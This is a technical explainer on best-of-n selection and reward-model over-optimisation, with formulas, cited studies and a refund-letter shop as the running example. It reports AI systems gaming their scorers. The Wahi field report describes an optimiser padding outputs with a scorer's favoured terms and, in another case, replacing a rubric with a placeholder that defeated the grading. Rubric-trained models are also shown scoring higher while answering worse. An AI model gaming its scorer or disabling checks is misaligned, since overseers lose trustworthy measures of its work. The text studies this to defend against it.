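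$$q_n(i) = F_i^{\,n} - F_{i-1}^{\,n}$$

Take the rare-error scorer with eight candidates. A draw scores no higher than c with probability 0.96 and no higher than b with probability 0.80. Answer c therefore wins with probability $0.96^8 - 0.80^8 = 0.554$. The same calculation gives 0.004 for a, 0.164 for b, 0.239 for d and 0.039 for e. The expected true quality is

$$0.164 \times 0.5 + 0.554 \times 0.9 + 0.239 \times 0.4 + 0.039 \times 0.1 = 0.68$$

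| Candidates | Rare-error scorer: average score | True quality | Common-error scorer: average score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 512 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

With the rare-error scorer, quality peaks at eight candidates. It then falls as d becomes the usual winner, and further once e replaces d. With the common-error scorer, adding even a second candidate lowers quality from 0.31 to 0.18.

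A check on ordinary answers would expose the common-error scorer, whose marks have a correlation of −0.43 with true quality, but not the rare-error scorer. The rare-error scorer's correlation is 0.93 because d and e make up only 4% of the output, and this is far higher than most of the within-prompt correlations that Landesberg measured. The shop could find the rare-error scorer's fault by drawing as many candidates as the finished system will and checking the letters that win.

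### How often the curve can turn

Khalaf and colleagues asked what shapes the quality curve can take as $n$ grows. Rank all possible answers by score, and let $u$ be an answer's position from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). Let $r(u)$ be the true quality at that position. If candidates are independent and scores never tie, the expected quality of the winner is

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\; n\,u^{n-1}\, du$$

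The factor $n u^{n-1}$ puts more weight on high scores as $n$ grows. The winner comes from the top 5% of scores 19% of the time with four candidates and 96% of the time with 64.

According to the theorem, $f$ either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. Quality can therefore keep rising, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The theorem applies when a larger $n$ shifts probability towards higher scores in a regular way, as it does in best-of-n.

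The theorem as published covers any bounded, nonnegative true quality, which is too general. For example, if $r(u) = u^{10} - 2.225\,u^{20} + \tfrac{4}{3}u^{30}$, quality rises until about 12 candidates, falls until about 56 and then rises again. The conclusion holds if $r$ changes direction at most once as the score rises. Both scorers in the five-answer example meet this condition. A scorer that overrates several kinds of answer may not, so anyone who measures quality at only two or three values of $n$ could miss a dip in quality.

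### Coverage and the cost of more candidates

Huang and colleagues prove limits on how far the returned answer can fall short of the ideal. Their coverage coefficient, which the first section introduced for a single ideal answer, is in general

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right]$$

where $\pi^*$ is the distribution of answers one would like to get. As before, $\varepsilon^2$ is the scorer's average squared error on ordinary candidates. Let $R$ be the top of the quality scale. Once $n$ is somewhat larger than $C$, the shortfall of best-of-n is, up to a constant factor, at most

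$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term covers the risk of drawing no good answer and shrinks as $n$ grows. The second covers the scorer's errors and grows with $n$. If we leave out the constants and the logarithm and set $C = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $R = 1$, the sum is 0.67 at 16 candidates, about 0.19 at 160 and 1.0 at 10,000.

Huang and colleagues also prove that the growing term can reflect an actual loss. For any $n$ above a small minimum, there is a task with good coverage on which best-of-n falls short by roughly $\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$. Suppose the generator writes a certain bad answer once in $n$ draws on average, and the scorer overrates it by $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. The average squared error is only $\varepsilon^2$ because the answer is rare, but a batch of $n$ candidates contains it about 63% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$,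 the overrating can be 0.1 points with four candidates and 0.4 with 64.

This is a worst case. If the scorer's only error is that it adds the same bonus to every candidate's score, as in the previous section, a larger $n$ does no harm.

Even with the best choice of $n$, the shortfall of best-of-n shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ in the worst case, while that of the best possible method shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$. For an error of 0.01, these are about 0.046 and 0.01, again ignoring constants. Best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ nearly matches the best method if none of the desired answers is much rarer in the generator's output than in $\pi^*$. But the minimum shortfall from the first section still applies to every selection method.

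### Experiments with trained reward models

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton drew wide attention to over-optimisation in 2022 with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy reward models on its preferences, which let them compare the gold and proxy scores of any answer. Under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the proxy score could keep rising after the gold score had begun to fall.

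Khalaf and colleagues used a similar design, with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the gold score rose and then fell. In others the proxy was wrong throughout, and the best policy was not to select at all.

The decline also appears when answers are graded as right or wrong. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B answer questions and used a small reward model, OASST, to choose among the answers. On the school mathematics problems of Cobbe and colleagues, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On a set of hard reasoning questions, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, much worse than with no selection at all.

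With better scorers, accuracy falls later or not at all. Huang and colleagues drew 8,192 candidates per problem from the small model Phi-3-Mini. On the same school problems, choosing with OASST lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while choosing with the larger ARMO-RM raised it by 13.1%.

### Experiments with prompted scorers

Much of the evidence at hundreds or thousands of candidates comes from trained reward models. For prompted scorers, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* reports results for up to 16 candidates. The small model Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them without running any code. With one candidate, it approved about 47% of programs, and 27% passed the hidden tests. With 16 candidates, it approved about 88% of the programs it chose, but only 29% passed.

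Ties may be part of the reason quality stayed flat here instead of falling. Suppose 10% of the shop's letters get full marks and ties are broken at random. With 64 letters, at least one almost certainly has full marks, so the shop is already sending a random letter from that group. Generating 512 letters changes almost nothing. A coarse scale wastes the extra letters, but it also limits how much selection can favor letters that benefit from the scorer's rarest mistakes. Adding up many criteria or repeated scores makes ties rarer and would weaken that limit.

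With 16 candidates, a larger scorer from the same family narrowed the gap between approval and correctness from 59 points to 38. An 8-billion-parameter model judging its own answers in competition mathematics also had a gap, of 35 points.

Some results for prompted scorers look better. In the September 2026 study of scoring formats, gains from best-of-n were still rising at 40 candidates, but the final grader used the same rubric as the scorers.

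### Whether several criteria protect

A total over several criteria is harder to push up by accident than a single mark, provided the errors on the criteria are independent. If each of $k$ criteria has error variance $\tau^2$, and any two errors have correlation $c$, the average of the $k$ grades has error variance

$$\tau^2\,\frac{1 + (k-1)\,c}{k}$$

With five criteria whose errors are independent, the typical error is 45% of what it would be with one criterion. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 77%, and no number of criteria can bring it below 71%.

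A letter's polish could cause correlated errors by raising its grades for accuracy, helpfulness and tone together. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* found a similar weakness in panels of scorers. Three scorers from two model families unanimously approved 16% of the wrong programs, more than twice the share expected if their errors were independent. The paper also proves that if every scorer responds to how plausible an answer looks, the most plausible wrong answers will pass under any voting rule in which an extra approval never counts against an answer.

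Scoring on criteria also doesn't protect qualities that the rubric omits. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on rubric scores for medical questions, using a fairly accurate scorer. Three leading models then compared its answers with the untrained model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they weren't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

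The rubrics help explain why. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than to list all the ways it could go wrong.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in medical consultations. Training on a rubric raised coverage of the required content by five points, but appropriateness, which the researchers had kept out of the training score, fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting level.

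Both studies used training, which can change a model's answers much more than selection can, but selecting letters with a rubric of things to include would favour long ones for the same reason. Among 64 letters, the shop is likely to find one that mentions store credit, the appeals process, the return period and the customer's disappointment, but doesn't state the refusal until the fourth paragraph. Criteria that reward brevity or penalise false or irrelevant statements would help.

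Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 cases in which the training scorer gave credit but all three stronger models did not. In 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the scorer inferred something the answer didn't state or support. In the other 29%, the answer mentioned a related point instead of the required one. A stronger scorer made about one-seventh as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria is a low-effort precaution against the most common type of mistake.

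The winner of a large batch usually comes from the top few percent of scores, so the most important criteria are those that separate very good answers from each other. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reaches this conclusion for training. In the paper's calculations, a scorer that ranks only the best 10% of answers correctly can guide training almost as well as a perfect one.

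In practice, rubrics were weakest at that end. Rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote from the prompt alone picked the better answer in 66% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40% of pairs from a stronger one, with ties counted as failures. GPT-4.1 then compared two strong answers at a time and added criteria that distinguished them. After four rounds, the rate for the stronger model rose from 40% to 49%. In long training runs, rubrics refined on varied, strong answers also delayed the decline in quality. The shop could refine its rubric the same way, by asking staff what makes one excellent letter better than another.

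### The scorer's favourite vocabulary

A score can easily rise without any improvement in the work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report, describes an example from a production system. One model looked for defects in contracts and explained each one. A prompted scorer checked whether the explanation matched a human reviewer's reasoning. A second model, the optimiser, kept rewriting the first model's instructions to raise its scores.

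The scorer gave too much weight to certain standard terms, and the optimiser's new instructions made the model open every explanation with a set passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in finding defects didn't change.

This was prompt optimisation, not selection among candidates. The evidence is also limited, because Wahi's test suites were small and each pass rate came from a single run. But best-of-n can exploit the same weakness by selecting an answer that happens to use the favoured terms. If one explanation in 20 uses them, a batch of 64 has a 96% chance of containing at least one. Pan and colleagues found a similar gap between scores and human judgement when essays were rewritten repeatedly.

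### Drawing fewer candidates

The simplest remedy is to stop adding candidates before quality falls. Khalaf and colleagues give an algorithm that uses a sample of answers with both proxy scores and trusted grades to find the best $n$. In the five-answer example with the rare-error scorer, it would choose $n = 8$.

The shop can do something similar by hand. For each of 100 past requests, it generates 64 letters and notes the first letter, then the highest-scoring letter among the first four, the first 16 and all 64. Staff then grade only those letters, at most 400 instead of 6,400. If the average grade stops rising after 16, the shop has no reason to pay for more than 16 letters per request.

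Using the same $n$ for every prompt is a compromise, because the best $n$ can differ between prompts and the shop can't tell at what $n$ quality will start to fall on a new request. The chosen $n$ also needs rechecking after any change to the generator, the scorer or the rubric.

### Softening the choice

Instead of always returning the top-scored candidate, a system can draw one at random in a way that favours high scores. Candidate $i$, with score $s_i$, wins with probability

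$$\frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda s_j}}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the choice is purely random, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-n. With $\lambda = 1$, the three refund letters that scored 22, 21 and 21 would be chosen 58%, 21% and 21% of the time.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 answers to one prompt, using a proxy they had made wrong only for the highest-scoring answers. When the proxy was wrong for the top 5%, and there were around 50 or more candidates, softened selection with the best $\lambda$ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. With trained proxies, softened selection also reached the peak of the curve without the later fall.

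Tuning $\lambda$ requires the same trusted grades as tuning $n$. A shop that pays for every letter will usually do better to generate fewer letters than to soften, because softening means paying for 50 letters and then partly ignoring their scores. Softening makes more sense when the candidates already exist.

### Pessimism about unusual answers

A more elaborate remedy is to distrust high scores for unusual answers. Huang and colleagues do this by limiting how much selection can favour any one answer. They give each candidate the weight

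$$w(y) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\hat r$ is the score, $\beta$ sets the degree of caution, and $\lambda$ is now a cut-off that makes the average weight equal to 1. The system goes through the candidates and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. With a suitable $\beta$, this method achieves the best guarantee possible under their assumptions, and the guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of candidates grows.

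The method's practical benefit depended on the scorer. With 8,192 candidates on the school mathematics problems and OASST as the scorer, ordinary best-of-n lost 5.6%, while the method gained 0.9%. With ARMO-RM as the scorer, the method gained 12.4%, slightly less than ordinary best-of-n. Many of the differences across tasks were small enough to be due to chance.

Yu and colleagues lower each answer's score separately, by an amount that depends on how unusual the answer is. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so the system subtracts a multiple of its prediction error from the score. In one case, this moved a long, wrong solution from first place among 1,000 answers to 996th. The table shows accuracy with 512 candidates.

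| Selection by | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Score minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On the two harder sets, ignoring the score and choosing the most ordinary answer worked best. The researchers had trained the network only on school mathematics, so the penalty carried over to other tasks better than the score did. But preferring ordinary answers could easily work against an unusually good letter.

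The method also needs access to a reward model's internals, which a commercial prompted scorer doesn't provide. The shop could approximate it by scoring each letter several times and subtracting a multiple of the spread. This would penalise letters with unstable scores, but it wouldn't catch a mistake the scorer makes every time.

### Checks that the scorer cannot override

Software can reject some bad candidates before scoring. In the five-answer example, if a check removed d and e, the rare-error scorer would rank the remaining answers correctly, and quality would rise towards 0.9 as $n$ grew. The shop could reject every letter that gives the wrong return period or promises a refund after day 30 without a stated exception.

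In Wahi's field report, a model reviewed each proposed prompt, but a failed mechanical check overruled it. The checks produced 13 rejections or reversals across about 50 rounds of optimisation. Six followed a drop in the measured pass rate, and three blocked instructions to read files or run commands. The checks caught problems, but these counts don't measure how many they missed.

In an early version of the system, the optimiser replaced a scorer's whole rubric with a placeholder, so the scorer's output no longer contained any grades. The software silently filled in a 3 for every missing grade. Because 3 was close to the human average, the scorer's measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken prompt. A system that selects letters should therefore treat a missing score as a failure, not as an average mark.

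For questions with a definite answer, a scorer can write its own answer before judging the candidate. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, this reduced the larger scorer's gap on programs from 38 points to 23 with 16 candidates. It increased the 1.7-billion-parameter scorer's gap from 59 points to 64, because that model's own solutions were mostly wrong. The method is harder to apply to refund letters, which have no single right version, though the scorer could first work out what the policy allows.

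### A final grader kept out of the selection

None of these remedies shows whether the returned answers are good. For that, the shop needs grades that play no part in choosing them.

A grader from another model family is only a partial safeguard. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training scorer detected the loss of quality but understated it. Mahmoud and colleagues' three graders came from different companies but still preferred the worse answers when they used the training rubric. The final grader should therefore judge some answers as a whole, without the rubric.

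The final grader must also stay out of the selection. If the shop tries 20 versions of a rubric and keeps the one that scores best with the final grader, it has started to optimise for that grader as well. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* tested a stronger form of this by training a model to satisfy three scorers at once. A fourth scorer, not used in the training, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to 85%, while true accuracy stayed the same.

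The shop's staff are the better final graders. Each month, they could compare the selected letter with a randomly chosen one for a small sample of requests, without knowing which is which. If they stop preferring the selected letters while the scores of those letters keep rising, the shop should draw fewer candidates until it finds the fault.
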